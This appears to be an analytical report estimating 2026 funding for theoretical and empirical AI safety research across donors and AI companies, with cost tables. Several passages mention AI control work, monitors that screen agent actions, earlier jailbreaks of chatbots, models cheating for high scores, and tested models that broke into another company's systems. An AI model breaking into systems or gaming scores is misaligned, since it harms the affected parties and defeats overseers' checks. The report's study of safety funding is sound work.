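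The grants fund both theoretical and empirical work. Longterm Wiki's *The University of Texas at Austin — Research on AI Safety* reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson received $1.65 million over three years to study questions where AI safety meets complexity theory, which is clearly theoretical. ELLIS Institute's *Coefficient Giving* announces $1 million for Maksym Andriushchenko's work on AI agents and evaluations, which is empirical. A team at Waterloo and Carleton won $412,500 over two years to make AI systems safer and more reliable (University of Waterloo's *Professors Pascal Poupart and Sriram Ganapathi awarded Coefficient Giving grant* (2025)).

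Theory received about 1–7% of Coefficient Giving's $157 million in technical grants in 2025. The minimum is $2 million, which counts Aaronson's grant and a quarter of the money for Timaeus. The maximum is $11 million, which assumes the $157 million was divided equally among the 21 areas and counts inductive biases and half of the work on rare misbehaviour as theory. The maximum is probably too high, since theorists cost less than teams that train models.

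### Resolution and the mathematicians' institute

Resolution could change that share considerably. Its founders come from Timaeus and UK AISI's alignment team, and include Geoffrey Irving, the institute's former chief scientist. The team that had run the Alignment Project was leaving UK AISI, which may help explain why the institute called a second round of the fund unlikely. If so, Resolution is partly the fund's successor, although it will do most of its research in-house and has only a small budget for grants to others.

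In its 2016 review, Open Philanthropy counted the prospect of transformative AI arriving soon against MIRI's mathematical research. Resolution's founders expect that superintelligence may arrive within a few years, yet they argue for funding theory now and want to speed it up by having AI systems do much of the work. They are also studying how neural networks learn and how people can supervise them, which is much closer to present-day AI than MIRI's idealised agents were.

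They add that theory makes automated research more reliable. Suppose AI agents propose 1,000 ideas for changing how developers train models, and only ten would improve safety. An experiment that wrongly approves 5% of bad ideas would pass about 50 of them along with the ten good ones, so only one in six approved ideas would be good. If a theoretical argument first ruled out 90% of the bad ideas and kept all the good ones, the experiment would wrongly approve only about five, and two-thirds of the approved ideas would be good.

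The argument's weak point is that researchers may not find such a theoretical filter. A proof is only useful if its definitions describe the real problem. *Resolution (fka Sequent)* acknowledges that choosing definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and that AI systems still have worse judgement about them than the best researchers. A flawed definition could eliminate the ten good ideas and leave the bad ones. The founders say they are not confident that automation will work in time.

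Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* divides the grant into a base of $108 million and a further $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, called it "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet" (Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026)). The grant's length is not public. Three years is a plausible guess, because Resolution aims to have 40–80 staff within two years and promises salaries well above those of most non-profits. Over three years, the grant would provide $36–53 million a year, while sixty people at $500,000 each, including overheads, would cost $30 million a year. The rest would cover a fair amount of computing but not the training of large models, which Resolution rules out.

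Neither side is likely to be small, so a reasonable range for theory's share is a third to two-thirds, or $12–36 million a year. Part of this will pay for AI systems that search for and check proofs. That still counts as theoretical safety work because it produces theorems, but it weakens the usual assumption that theory needs little computing power. Theory spending could therefore rise much faster than the number of theorists.

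Coefficient Giving is also making a smaller grant, initially $10 million, to the Mathematical AI Safety Institute, whose scientific director is Jacob Tsimerman, a winner of the 2026 Fields Medal. Hemmadi (2026), in *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute*, reports that the institute will bring up to 30 mathematics professors to the San Francisco area for a semester to work with AI engineers and find ways to quantify risks. Some of the professors may do experiments. If the money lasts two years and half to all of the work is theoretical, the grant adds $2.5–5 million a year to the narrow count.

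Coefficient Giving approved Tsimerman's grant 12 days after the first conversation and Resolution's after six weeks. This speed reflects a simpler approval process and forecasts that transformative AI will arrive sooner, both of which also benefit empirical groups. But the funder has also become more willing to back theory. On the assumptions above, theory would receive $60–128 million of its technical commitments in 2026, or about 15–32% if the total is $400 million. Most of the increase comes from one grant, and nearly a third of that grant is conditional.

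### Large grants for experiments

Redwood Research, a technical non-profit in California, will receive more than $70 million over two years. It is best known for work on AI control, which tests whether developers can use a model safely even if it is trying to cause harm. Hardly any of Redwood's funding is likely to pay for theory. The funding comes to at least $35 million a year, close to what Resolution's base grant would provide over three years.

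FAR.AI, which studies how to make AI systems robust to attack and how to detect deception, reported over $30 million in commitments during 2025. Coefficient Giving alone committed $28.7 million over three years in September 2025, according to Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — AI Safety Research and Field-building*. FAR.AI described its supporters as a diverse group, but if the $30 million total is only slightly rounded down, the other four named funders committed very little that year.

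FAR.AI planned to expand its research staff from 15 to at least 30, but it also planned a governance team, a programme for more than 20 fellows a year and an extra annual workshop. If research takes half to two-thirds of the roughly $10 million a year, it receives $5–7 million. FAR.AI mentions "formal safety cases", but these are structured arguments that a system is safe and usually depend on test results, so the narrow count is close to zero.

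Schmidt Sciences runs a smaller programme, AI Safety Science, which gave $10 million to 27 projects, or about $370,000 each. It funds "foundational" research, which can mean theorems but often means careful experiments. One recipient, Zico Kolter, studies why attacks that work on one AI model also work on others, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Kolter Joins New $10M AI Safety Science Program*. His earlier work found ways round the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude and Bard. A theory of why attacks transfer would be valuable, but researchers discovered the effect through experiments and would test any explanation the same way. If the programme lasts two years and 10–30% of its money goes to theory, the narrow count is $0.5–1.5 million a year.

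### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, could become one of the largest safety donors. The survey lists no AI safety funding from it in 2025. The foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund* reports $40.5 million in grants to 208 community organisations that December, but none of that was for AI safety.

In *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, board chair Taylor says he expects the Foundation to invest at least $1 billion over the following year across medicine, jobs, community programmes and "AI resilience", which includes safety research. Wojciech Zaremba, the OpenAI co-founder who runs the resilience programme, writes in *Resilience in the age of AI* that the Foundation was finalising more than $130 million of resilience grants, covering biosecurity, cybersecurity, the effect of AI on young people and the safety of AI models.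 He explains that OpenAI's early team regarded technical alignment as the main problem, but he now considers it one part of a larger one.

If the four subjects received equal shares, model safety would get about $33 million of the $130 million, or $63 million of the $250 million projected in the survey. Counting the whole $250 million as technical safety funding would then overstate that funding about fourfold. At the start of October, the OpenAI Foundation's newest item on AI resilience was still Zaremba's essay, which names no recipients, so the amount awarded for model safety is zero until the foundation names some.

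The Foundation has been quicker to announce grants in other areas:

| Purpose | Sum announced |
|---|---|
| First life-sciences grants, April 2026 | $100 million |
| Public health data, September 2026 | over $125 million |
| Community organisations, 2025 and 2026 funds | $100 million |
| AI model safety | no separate sum |

The health-data figure comes from *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026). *Supporting Communities* (OpenAI Foundation, 2026) lists the 163 organisations that share the second community fund of $50 million. The $7.5 million for the Alignment Project came from OpenAI, the company, so it does not belong in the Foundation's total or in this table.

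The OpenAI Foundation's future model-safety grants will probably be mostly empirical. It has advertised for a founding grantmaker in this area, and the job notice, *Program Officer, AI Model Safety*, describes a portfolio of independent testing, industry standards, AI control and foundational research. Candidates should know about evaluations, interpretability and alignment, but the notice does not list mathematics as a requirement. In September 2026 the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, who founded ARC, to its board, which receives the grant recommendations. He may support theoretical work, but he also did much to bring about the field's turn toward empirical research.

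### Dependence on AI wealth

Much of the next wave of philanthropy depends on the value of AI companies. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports Berger's projection that AI wealth will add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI complete their planned IPOs. Only a small part would go to AI safety, but even 2% would be $800 million a year, more than donors are likely to commit to technical research in 2026. If AI shares fell sharply, donors might cut their grants just as the companies were cutting their own research budgets.

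Resolution is especially vulnerable because Coefficient Giving is its only funder so far. Resolution's founders hope to raise at least ten times their original target if the first results are good. It could pass the trend test on its first grant and still fail the durability test three years later.

The table gives annual figures for the grants. It leaves out Coefficient Giving's smaller 2026 technical grants, which have no published total. Most of FAR.AI's money is part of Coefficient Giving's 2025 grants, and the Timaeus grants also appear under the smaller theory groups.

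| Grant or programme | Headline sum | Period | Annualised sum | Narrow count, per year | Broad count, per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, technical grants of 2025 | $157 million | two years (assumed) | $78.5 million | $1.0–5.6 million | $1.6–7.5 million |
| Resolution | $108–160 million | three years (assumed) | $36–53 million | $12–36 million | $36–53 million |
| Mathematical AI Safety Institute | $10 million | two years (assumed) | $5 million | $2.5–5 million | $5 million |
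| Redwood Research | over $70 million | two years | $35 million | about $0 | about $0 |
| FAR.AI | over $30 million | three years | $10 million | about $0 | about $0 |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | two years (assumed) | $5 million | $0.5–1.5 million | $0.5–1.5 million |

The narrow counts total $16–48 million a year, and Resolution accounts for three-quarters of that. The programmes and groups in the earlier sections total roughly $14–41 million before overlap is removed, so one donor's decisions in summer 2026 may have about doubled the money committed to theory.

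## Anthropic's spending on safety research

AI companies also fund their own safety research. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is the best documented of these companies and probably spends about $1.4 billion a year on safety research, nearly all of it empirical. That estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three. It combines one week of measured computing use with expenses from a share prospectus, and it relies on assumptions about how computing costs are divided and how many people work on safety.

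### The 6% share

In September 2026, days after its chief executive called for a coordinated slowdown in AI development, Anthropic published figures on how it uses its compute (computing power). The company said it chose this measure because compute is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research (Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*).

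Safety research took about 6% of Anthropic's R&D compute in the week of 13 to 20 July, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report. R&D compute is the computing power a laboratory uses for research and model development, not for serving customers, so safety's share of all Anthropic's compute is smaller than 6%.

Anthropic calls the figure conservative because it counts only research that doesn't also make models more capable. It also leaves out the compute for safety classifiers, the programs that screen Claude's conversations for misuse. Suppose 70% of R&D compute goes to capabilities alone, 24% to work that helps both capabilities and safety, and 6% to safety alone. Under Anthropic's rule, the safety share would be 6%, but adding half of the mixed work would raise it to 18%.

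The company also warns that safety research usually needs much less compute than training a frontier model, so the share is a poor guide to overall effort. Ten researchers testing whether a finished model lies might run it 100,000 times at five cents a run, for $5,000, while ten researchers training its successor might use hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of compute. Consistent with this explanation, safety's share doubles to about 12% if one counts only the R&D that AI systems carry out themselves, presumably because the largest training runs no longer dominate the total.

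One week is also a short sample, and the safety share would be lower during a large training run than between runs. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that companies report such figures regularly and have outside auditors check them. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how this could work. A company would log every computing job with its owner, chip type and purpose, convert the hours on different chips into a common unit, and sort the jobs into categories. It might publish the result every two weeks, along with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that are not capabilities research.

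Dean and Larsen think that strong auditing could limit the error to about 6% even if companies tried to cheat. If they mean 6% of all compute, the error could exceed Anthropic's entire safety share. Auditors could then police a slowdown fairly well and still learn little about safety spending. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it plans to have independent evaluators from several organisations monitor figures like these.

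The safety share can also rise without new money. In Dean and Larsen's example of a coordinated slowdown, capabilities research falls from 66% of a company's compute to 20%. If safety research stayed at 4% of all compute, its share of R&D compute would rise from about 6% to 17%.

### The share prospectus

Anthropic had to publish accounts before it could sell shares to the public, and it filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives the main figures. Compute and infrastructure cost $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as much as a year earlier. Revenue was $16.286 billion and the operating loss was $693 million, so operating costs were about $17 billion, and compute and infrastructure made up 53% of them.

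The filing does not appear to state a safety budget. EconoTimes mentions none, and neither do the ten main takeaways that Mowshowitz (2026) draws from a close reading in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. He thinks Anthropic wanted to sound as much like a normal company as possible and played down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. If so, it would have had little reason to volunteer a large safety budget. The finding that no budget is stated is tentative because Anthropic has since amended the filing. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) is dated 17 November. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that an earlier amendment added text on AI safety.

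Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh shareholders' profits against the responsible development of AI. That duty does not require them to spend any particular amount on safety.

EconoTimes also doesn't give a separate figure for research and development, so the estimate has to assume how much of the compute bill is R&D. Dean and Larsen's example of a company without a slowdown puts R&D at 68% of compute, with 21% for customers, 4% for safeguard classifiers and 7% idle. They invented these numbers as an illustration, but the safety part of their R&D compute is almost exactly 6%, so they may have had Anthropic in mind.

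A range of 40–70% of compute seems reasonable for Anthropic. If all the rest went to serving customers, it would cost 16% of revenue at the top of the range and 33% at the bottom. Both figures are believable for a software company whose product needs a lot of computing.

Costs also grew quickly after June. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that Anthropic's revenue reached $17 billion that quarter. Rijo puts the quarter's operating loss at $567 million and links it to $5 billion of short-term compute. Operating costs were therefore about $17.6 billion, more than in the first half of the year. If compute was again 53% of the total, it cost about $9.3 billion.

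### Low, middle and high estimates

The estimate adds the cost of compute for safety research to the cost of the people who do it:

safety spending = (total compute cost × R&D share × safety share) + (safety staff × cost per person)

The low case for total compute doubles the first-half bill, and the high case quadruples the third-quarter estimate. The middle case is a 2026 forecast that assumes the fourth quarter cost as much as the third.

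The middle case uses the reported safety share of 6%. The low case uses 4%, in case safety's share was unusually high in the July week. The high case uses 9%, which counts a small part of the mixed work as safety.

The staff figures are guesses that assume 200 to 600 people at $1–2 million each, including shares and overheads. In the middle case, staff cost $525 million, about 3% of Anthropic's spending on everything except compute at its first-half rate. That doesn't seem excessive for a company with several safety teams, but estimates from headcount alone would be very uncertain.

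| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total compute, per year | $17.9 billion | $27 billion | $37 billion |
| R&D share of compute | 40% | 55% | 70% |
| R&D compute | $7.2 billion | $14.9 billion | $25.9 billion |
| Safety share of R&D compute | 4% | 6% | 9% |
| Compute for safety research | $0.29 billion | $0.89 billion | $2.33 billion |
| Safety staff | 200 | 350 | 600 |
| Cost per person | $1 million | $1.5 million | $2 million |
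| Staff cost | $0.20 billion | $0.53 billion | $1.20 billion |
| Safety spending | $0.5 billion | $1.4 billion | $3.5 billion |

If 6% of R&D compute goes to safety, each $1 billion of R&D compute includes $60 million for safety. Anyone with a better figure for Anthropic's R&D compute can use this ratio to correct the middle case. If the figure were $10 billion, safety research would use $600 million of compute, and the total would be about $1.1 billion.

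The next table changes one input at a time and leaves the others at their middle values.

| Input changed | Result at low value | Result at high value | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety share of R&D compute | $1.12 billion | $1.86 billion | $0.74 billion |
| Total compute | $1.12 billion | $1.75 billion | $0.63 billion |
| Number of safety staff | $1.19 billion | $1.79 billion | $0.60 billion |
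| R&D share of compute | $1.17 billion | $1.66 billion | $0.49 billion |
| Cost per person | $1.24 billion | $1.59 billion | $0.35 billion |

The safety share affects the result most, though not by much. It is the only one of the five inputs that Anthropic has measured and published directly, so its range reflects doubts about the definition and the choice of week. Changing any one input alone keeps the total between $1.1 billion and $1.9 billion. The extreme cases require all five inputs to be wrong in the same direction, which is possible but unlikely.

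The formula also assumes that a unit of compute costs the same whoever uses it, which may be wrong. If safety researchers mostly use older, cheaper chips while the newest ones train the next model, they could use 6% of the compute but account for less than 6% of the cost.

Even if safety research's share of Anthropic's compute stayed constant, spending on it would have increased greatly. If R&D took 55% of compute and safety took 6% of that in both years, compute for safety research would have risen from $77 million in the first half of 2025 to $295 million in the first half of 2026. The extra $218 million over six months is more than Resolution's entire grant, and it would have come without Anthropic giving safety higher priority. Nobody outside the company knows whether the share was constant.

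### How much of the work is theoretical

Theoretical research barely shows up in measurements of compute, since a mathematician may need only a laptop. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) propose rules for classifying what AI companies do with their compute, and they treat activities that use little of it as negligible. That is sensible for their purpose of slowing AI progress, but a company could double its theoretical work without visibly changing such figures, so evidence about theory has to come from what the safety teams publish.

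Anthropic's *Alignment* page describes two main activities of its alignment team, both empirical. Some researchers develop methods, environments and datasets for training Claude to be helpful, harmless and honest. Others test how models behave in a wide range of circumstances and build safeguards around them.

The team's recent publications are similar. One investigates unintended actions that Claude took during evaluations and internal use, and another assesses its behaviour in several cybersecurity incidents. The title of a third, *The persona selection model*, suggests a more general explanation of how models behave, so part of it might count as theory. Anthropic's interpretability research also seems experimental. In one recent study, researchers trained Claude to translate the numbers inside a model into readable text.

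Anthropic may still employ a few people who mainly prove theorems or build formal models. If it employs up to ten, they would cost up to $15 million a year at the middle estimate of cost per person. That upper figure is at most about 1% of Anthropic's safety spending, but it exceeds the Alignment Project's narrow count of $4.2–11.3 million a year. The same money would employ fewer theorists at Anthropic than at Resolution, because the assumed cost per person is three times as high. Anthropic's contribution to the Alignment Project, an unpublished amount, would be additional.

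### Whether the safety work is product work

Some critics would object that much of this is ordinary product development. The alignment team's page partly supports them, since it says the team also works on the ideal "persona" for Claude. Customers want an assistant that is honest, follows instructions and doesn't embarrass them, so even a company with no interest in catastrophic risk would pay for much of the same training. Commercial pressure is also growing. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes Anthropic as a $1 trillion public company that is losing allies who helped make it.

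The objection applies more to the staff than to the compute. Anthropic's 6% already excludes research that also makes models more capable, which probably covers much of the training that customers would pay for. It also excludes the misuse classifiers, although they protect the public as well as the company's reputation. The figure could still include some product work, because changes such as adjusting Claude's tone don't make Claude more capable or much safer. Westover and Sheffield therefore list narrow product development separately from narrow safety work.

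Anthropic has long held that effective safety research requires close contact with frontier systems, which are also its products, and it repeats this view in a research agenda for its in-house institute (Anthropic, 2026). Training methods that work on a small model may fail on a large one, and researchers can find out only by trying them on the large one.

Monitoring is probably the best example. In August 2026, Anthropic analysed more than a billion decisions by AI agents working on its systems, according to IT之家. A monitor that checks actions before they happen blocked about one in 47,000. Other monitors review finished work and flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and the 50 or so most serious go to human reviewers. A billion decisions can include the kind of failures ARC studies, which are too rare to show up in ordinary tests. A failure that happens once in ten million decisions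 would occur about 100 times in a billion.

This shows that some safety research is much easier inside a company that uses its own models heavily. But not all of Anthropic's spending on monitoring is research. Once a monitor works, running it is an operating cost, and researchers eventually learn almost nothing from further checks. Some safety research also doesn't require building the model. UK AISI does a good deal of testing with priority access to other organisations' systems, though outsiders can rarely change how a company trains its models.

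Safety experiments count as empirical safety work even when they also help sales, but routine improvements to Claude's manner do not. If a quarter to a half of the safety staff's time went to such improvements, the middle estimate would fall from $1.4 billion to $1.2–1.3 billion. Removing half of both the compute and staff costs would leave $0.7 billion, still within the range.

| | Anthropic, at 2026 rates |
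|---|---|
| Headline sum | none published |
| Period | one year |
| Annualised sum | $0.5–3.5 billion (middle case $1.4 billion) |
| Narrow count, per year | $0–15 million |
| Broad count, per year | $0–15 million |

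## Safety teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind has published a safety budget or a compute share like Anthropic's 6%, so estimates have to start from the number of people who work on safety. On the assumptions below, OpenAI spends about $0.8 billion a year on safety research and Google DeepMind about $0.3 billion, but either figure could be several times too high or too low. Almost none of the money pays for theory. OpenAI once promised a specific amount of compute for safety but, by most accounts, never delivered it.

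### Counting the staff

The best figure for OpenAI comes from Zico Kolter, a member of its board, who testified in May 2026 in the trial between Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. He said about 200 people work on safety at the company, according to the courtroom news report *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI*. That is between 4% and 5% of its staff, which Palazzolo, a journalist at The Information, puts at roughly 4,500.

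Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, made what she calls a rough estimate of safety staff at leading AI companies. According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a summary of her column, she found about 373 people working full-time on safety at four companies with more than 11,000 employees. About 200 were at OpenAI and two or three at xAI. There is no separate figure for Google DeepMind, but subtraction leaves about 170 for it and Anthropic together, or 85 each if split evenly.

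That is far fewer than the 200–600 people assumed for Anthropic in the previous section. Assuming 85 safety staff instead would lower Anthropic's middle estimate from $1.4 billion to about $1.0 billion. Olson may have used a narrower definition, and Anthropic has grown since March, so the original range still seems usable. Its upper half now looks less likely, though.

Different definitions probably explain another mismatch. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, an independent survey, counted 620 full-time technical safety staff in the whole field, and OpenAI's 200 would be nearly a third of them. The survey includes only teams that work full-time on technical safety or interpretability. Its counts for the large companies are based partly on research agendas and published papers, which would miss people whose work isn't published.

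Another approach is to count publications instead of staff. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* uses a language model to judge, from titles alone, whether 59 OpenAI posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 Google DeepMind papers concern safety. These counts can show a trend within one company, but they are a poor measure of spending, because one paper may need a month of one person's time and another may need thousands of chips.

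### Where a safety team ends

Some of Kolter's 200 people do not do research. He listed a safety systems team for guardrails and evaluations, a preparedness team for severe risks, an alignment team, a model policy team that writes rules for how models should behave, and other teams that carry out investigations. If only half of the 200 run experiments or take measurements, the research staff is about 100.

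The number could also be too low, because researchers elsewhere in the company work on safety part of the time. In July 2026 OpenAI merged its safety and research organisations under one vice president (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*). Gizmodo identifies her as Mia Glaese, who was already head of alignment. A merger like this can change how many people are counted as "safety staff" even if nobody starts or stops a project.

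Better organisation charts would only partly solve the problem of measuring safety spending. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), writes in *An Alien Mind* that progress on alignment has generally been intertwined with progress in AI as a whole. One of his examples is training on human feedback, which made models safer and the first chatbots useful enough to sell. That work would not count as safety research under Anthropic's rule, which excludes research that also improves capabilities, but under a looser rule OpenAI could count much of its research organisation.

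A range of 100 to 300 people for OpenAI allows for both problems. Staff have also left OpenAI since Kolter testified, and CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* covers dismissals in October 2026. For Google DeepMind, 40 to 200 seems reasonable. The low figure is about a quarter of Olson's remainder, and the high one is all of the remainder plus some growth.

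### The promise of 20%

Headcounts don't include compute, which may well cost more than the staff. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, so even a small share for safety would be expensive. OpenAI's 2023 promise of compute for safety looks like a convenient basis for estimating this spending.

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to look for ways to control AI systems far more intelligent than people. Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist, and the researcher Jan Leike led it. The company said it would dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the work.

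The team never found out what the 20% promise meant in practice. According to *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), one person familiar with the team's work said it could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% in each, or 1–2% at first with most of the compute in the final year. The promise also covered only computers that OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If OpenAI's total capacity then doubled every year, 20% of those computers' capacity would be 10% of the total after one year and 5% after two.

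| Year of the promise | OpenAI's capacity | Team's share at 20 units a year | Team's share at 5 units a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 units | 20% | 5% |
| Second | 200 units | 10% | 2.5% |
| Third | 400 units | 5% | 1.3% |
| Fourth | 800 units | 2.5% | 0.6% |

So OpenAI could have kept its word in full and still given the team less than 3% of its compute in the fourth year.

About six people told Kahn that the team never received anything close to 20%. Its compute came from the ordinary budget, which the company revises every quarter, and managers routinely refused its requests for more between revisions. In December 2023 the team published experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but one source said the shortage held up more ambitious ideas. Kahn's sources were anonymous and OpenAI did not respond to him, but Leike said publicly when he resigned in May 2024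 that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

OpenAI disbanded the team that month and reassigned its remaining members, about 25 in all. By August, several more of the company's safety researchers had left, along with co-founder John Schulman, Fortune (2024) reported.

Most sources said the team's access to compute became worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman and Altman returned within days. One said the team had been short of compute from the start. The sources thought that only Sutskever had enough influence to win compute for the team, so its budget depended on his standing in the company.

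A grant to an outside organisation is harder to abandon quietly than an internal promise, because the recipient notices when the money doesn't arrive. With Superalignment, OpenAI made the promise, chose how to measure it and divided up the compute. Employees who left also risked losing their shares if they criticised the company. The spending total therefore excludes the promise. The only cost outsiders can estimate is the pay of about 25 people, perhaps $25–50 million a year at the rates used below.

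### What OpenAI discloses in 2026

OpenAI published another 20% figure in August 2026, after models it was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the cost of its expanded monitoring at roughly 20% of the inference compute (compute used to run models rather than train them) being monitored. If OpenAI monitors $1 billion of inference, the monitoring costs about another $200 million. But The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* (2026) notes that the company did not say how much of its compute it monitors.

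The monitoring starts with small detectors that inspect a model's internal activity at every token (roughly a word) it produces. They pass anything suspicious to larger AI investigators, which read the model's reasoning and check its actions. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the run unless they can establish within 30 minutes that nothing is wrong. The estimate below covers research on such a system but not the daily cost of running it.

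OpenAI also stopped some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold. This delayed its products but does not count as research spending. Restricting one model also does not necessarily free compute for safety. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that after new restrictions on its Astra models in August, the chips allocated to training experiments with them fell by 59% in a week. Work on other models took up about 85% of the difference.

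Experts told Fortune (2026) that the compute used to investigate the break-in probably cost $4–15 million, about as much as the Alignment Project spends on theory in a year.

### From headcount to dollars

The estimate multiplies the number of safety staff by the cost of each person and the compute that person uses:

safety spending = safety staff × (pay and overheads per person + compute per person)

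Public evidence on pay is limited. OpenAI advertised a salary of about $550,000 for a head of preparedness, according to Fortune (2025). Most researchers presumably have lower salaries, but shares, taxes, offices and support staff add a lot to the cost per person. The estimate uses $1–2 million per person, as for Anthropic. This may be somewhat high for Google DeepMind because it has many staff in London.

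The low case for compute includes only the AI agents that researchers use for coding and other tasks. In August 2026 the median member of OpenAI's research organisation used over $600 of agent inference a day at customer prices, and the top tenth used over $7,000 each. Average use was at least $940 a day per person (a tenth of $7,000 plus four-tenths of $600), or about $235,000 over 250 working days. OpenAI pays less than customers do, but the figure leaves out the compute for researchers' experiments.

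The middle case uses $2.5 million of compute per person, which is the middle estimate of Anthropic's safety compute divided by its assumed staff of 350. The high case doubles that figure because Anthropic may have fewer than 350 safety staff.

| | OpenAI, low | OpenAI, middle | OpenAI, high | Google DeepMind, low | Google DeepMind, middle | Google DeepMind, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety staff | 100 | 200 | 300 | 40 | 85 | 200 |
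| Pay and overheads per person | $1 million | $1.5 million | $2 million | $1 million | $1.5 million | $2 million |
| Compute per person | $0.25 million | $2.5 million | $5 million | $0.25 million | $2.5 million | $5 million |
| Staff cost | $100 million | $300 million | $600 million | $40 million | $128 million | $400 million |
| Compute cost | $25 million | $500 million | $1,500 million | $10 million | $213 million | $1,000 million |
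| Safety spending | $125 million | $800 million | $2,100 million | $50 million | $340 million | $1,400 million |

The low cases are close to lower bounds. The middle cases assume that safety researchers at all three companies use similar amounts of compute, and Superalignment's history is a reason to doubt this for OpenAI. These figures exclude grants from the OpenAI Foundation, which go to outsiders.

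Both ranges would narrow most if the companies disclosed how much they spend on safety compute, in dollars. For OpenAI, only the staff cost would then be uncertain, and the gap between the low and high estimates would shrink from about $2 billion to $0.5 billion. If OpenAI instead disclosed a headcount of exactly 200, the gap would still be about $1.2 billion. For Google DeepMind, a headcount would narrow the range nearly as much as the compute figure and would be much easier to publish.

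OpenAI could probably produce the compute figure, because it already sorts some of its computing by purpose. It reports that most of the chips used for Astra training experiments between 20 July and 6 August went to testing safety and security improvements. Outsiders might be able to check the figure, since OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced in November that four organisations, including METR, would examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. A percentage alone would be less useful until OpenAI publishes its total compute costs, as Anthropic has.

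### Theory inside the companies

OpenAI's safety research is overwhelmingly empirical. Its teams train models to be honest about what they did, improve the systems that score a model's behaviour during training, and try to stop models from earning high scores by cheating. Pachocki describes deep learning as largely an experimental science. He considers the central problem to be generalisation, meaning whether a model that behaves well in training will also behave well in unfamiliar situations. He thinks a satisfactory theory of this is unlikely soon without help from more powerful AI, and concludes that testing alignment methods is arguably more important than the methods themselves.

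This preference dates back at least to the end of Superalignment, when Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, set out an approach that Kahn describes as putting much more weight on testing current models than on theories about future ones. But Superalignment was mainly an experimental team, so closing it took little money away from theory.

Pachocki's exception for more powerful AI is similar to Resolution's reason for funding theory now, which is that its founders expect AI systems to do much of the mathematics. OpenAI has so far supported such theory mostly by funding outside work, through its £5.6 million for the Alignment Project. At $1.5 million per person, that would pay for about five theorists at OpenAI for a year.

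Google DeepMind has a clearer record in theory, particularly on debate. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed the method at OpenAI in 2018, and all three later left the company. The early theory assumed that the honest debater had unlimited computing power. In 2023 Irving, then at Google DeepMind, and two colleagues proved that for certain problems the honest debater can win with a feasible amount of computation even if its opponent uses vastly more. The proof is clearly theoretical safety work and a forerunner of the prover-estimator debate described earlier.

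The company's work on debate also includes experiments. In 2024 Zachary Kenton and colleagues had strong language models argue before weaker models acting as judges. Judges did better after a debate than after hearing from a single adviser that might have been assigned the wrong answer. They clearly did better than judges who answered alone mainly when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not see. This work counts as empirical even though it tests a theoretical idea, because a theorem about who wins a debate doesn't settle whether a judge with blind spots will recognise the winner.

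Neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind publishes how many theorists it employs. If OpenAI has up to ten, they would cost up to $15 million a year at the middle rate of pay. Google DeepMind's record suggests it has at least two, so its estimated cost starts at $3 million a year.

| | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Headline sum | none published | none published |
| Period | one year | one year |
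| Annualised sum | $0.1–2.1 billion (middle case $0.8 billion) | $0.05–1.4 billion (middle case $0.3 billion) |
| Narrow count, per year | $0–15 million | $3–15 million |
| Broad count, per year | $0–15 million | $3–15 million |

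## The two sides compared

Theoretical safety work receives roughly $30–128 million a year. That is 1–4% of the roughly $3.1 billion that governments, donors and three leading AI companies spend on technical safety research. Without the companies' spending, theory's share is 4–19%. Theorists make up about a tenth of the researchers, which is more than their 1–4% share of total spending because they use little computing power.

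### The combined figures

All amounts in the next two tables are in millions of dollars.

| Case | Headline sum | Period | Annualised sum | Narrow count, per year | Broad count, per year |
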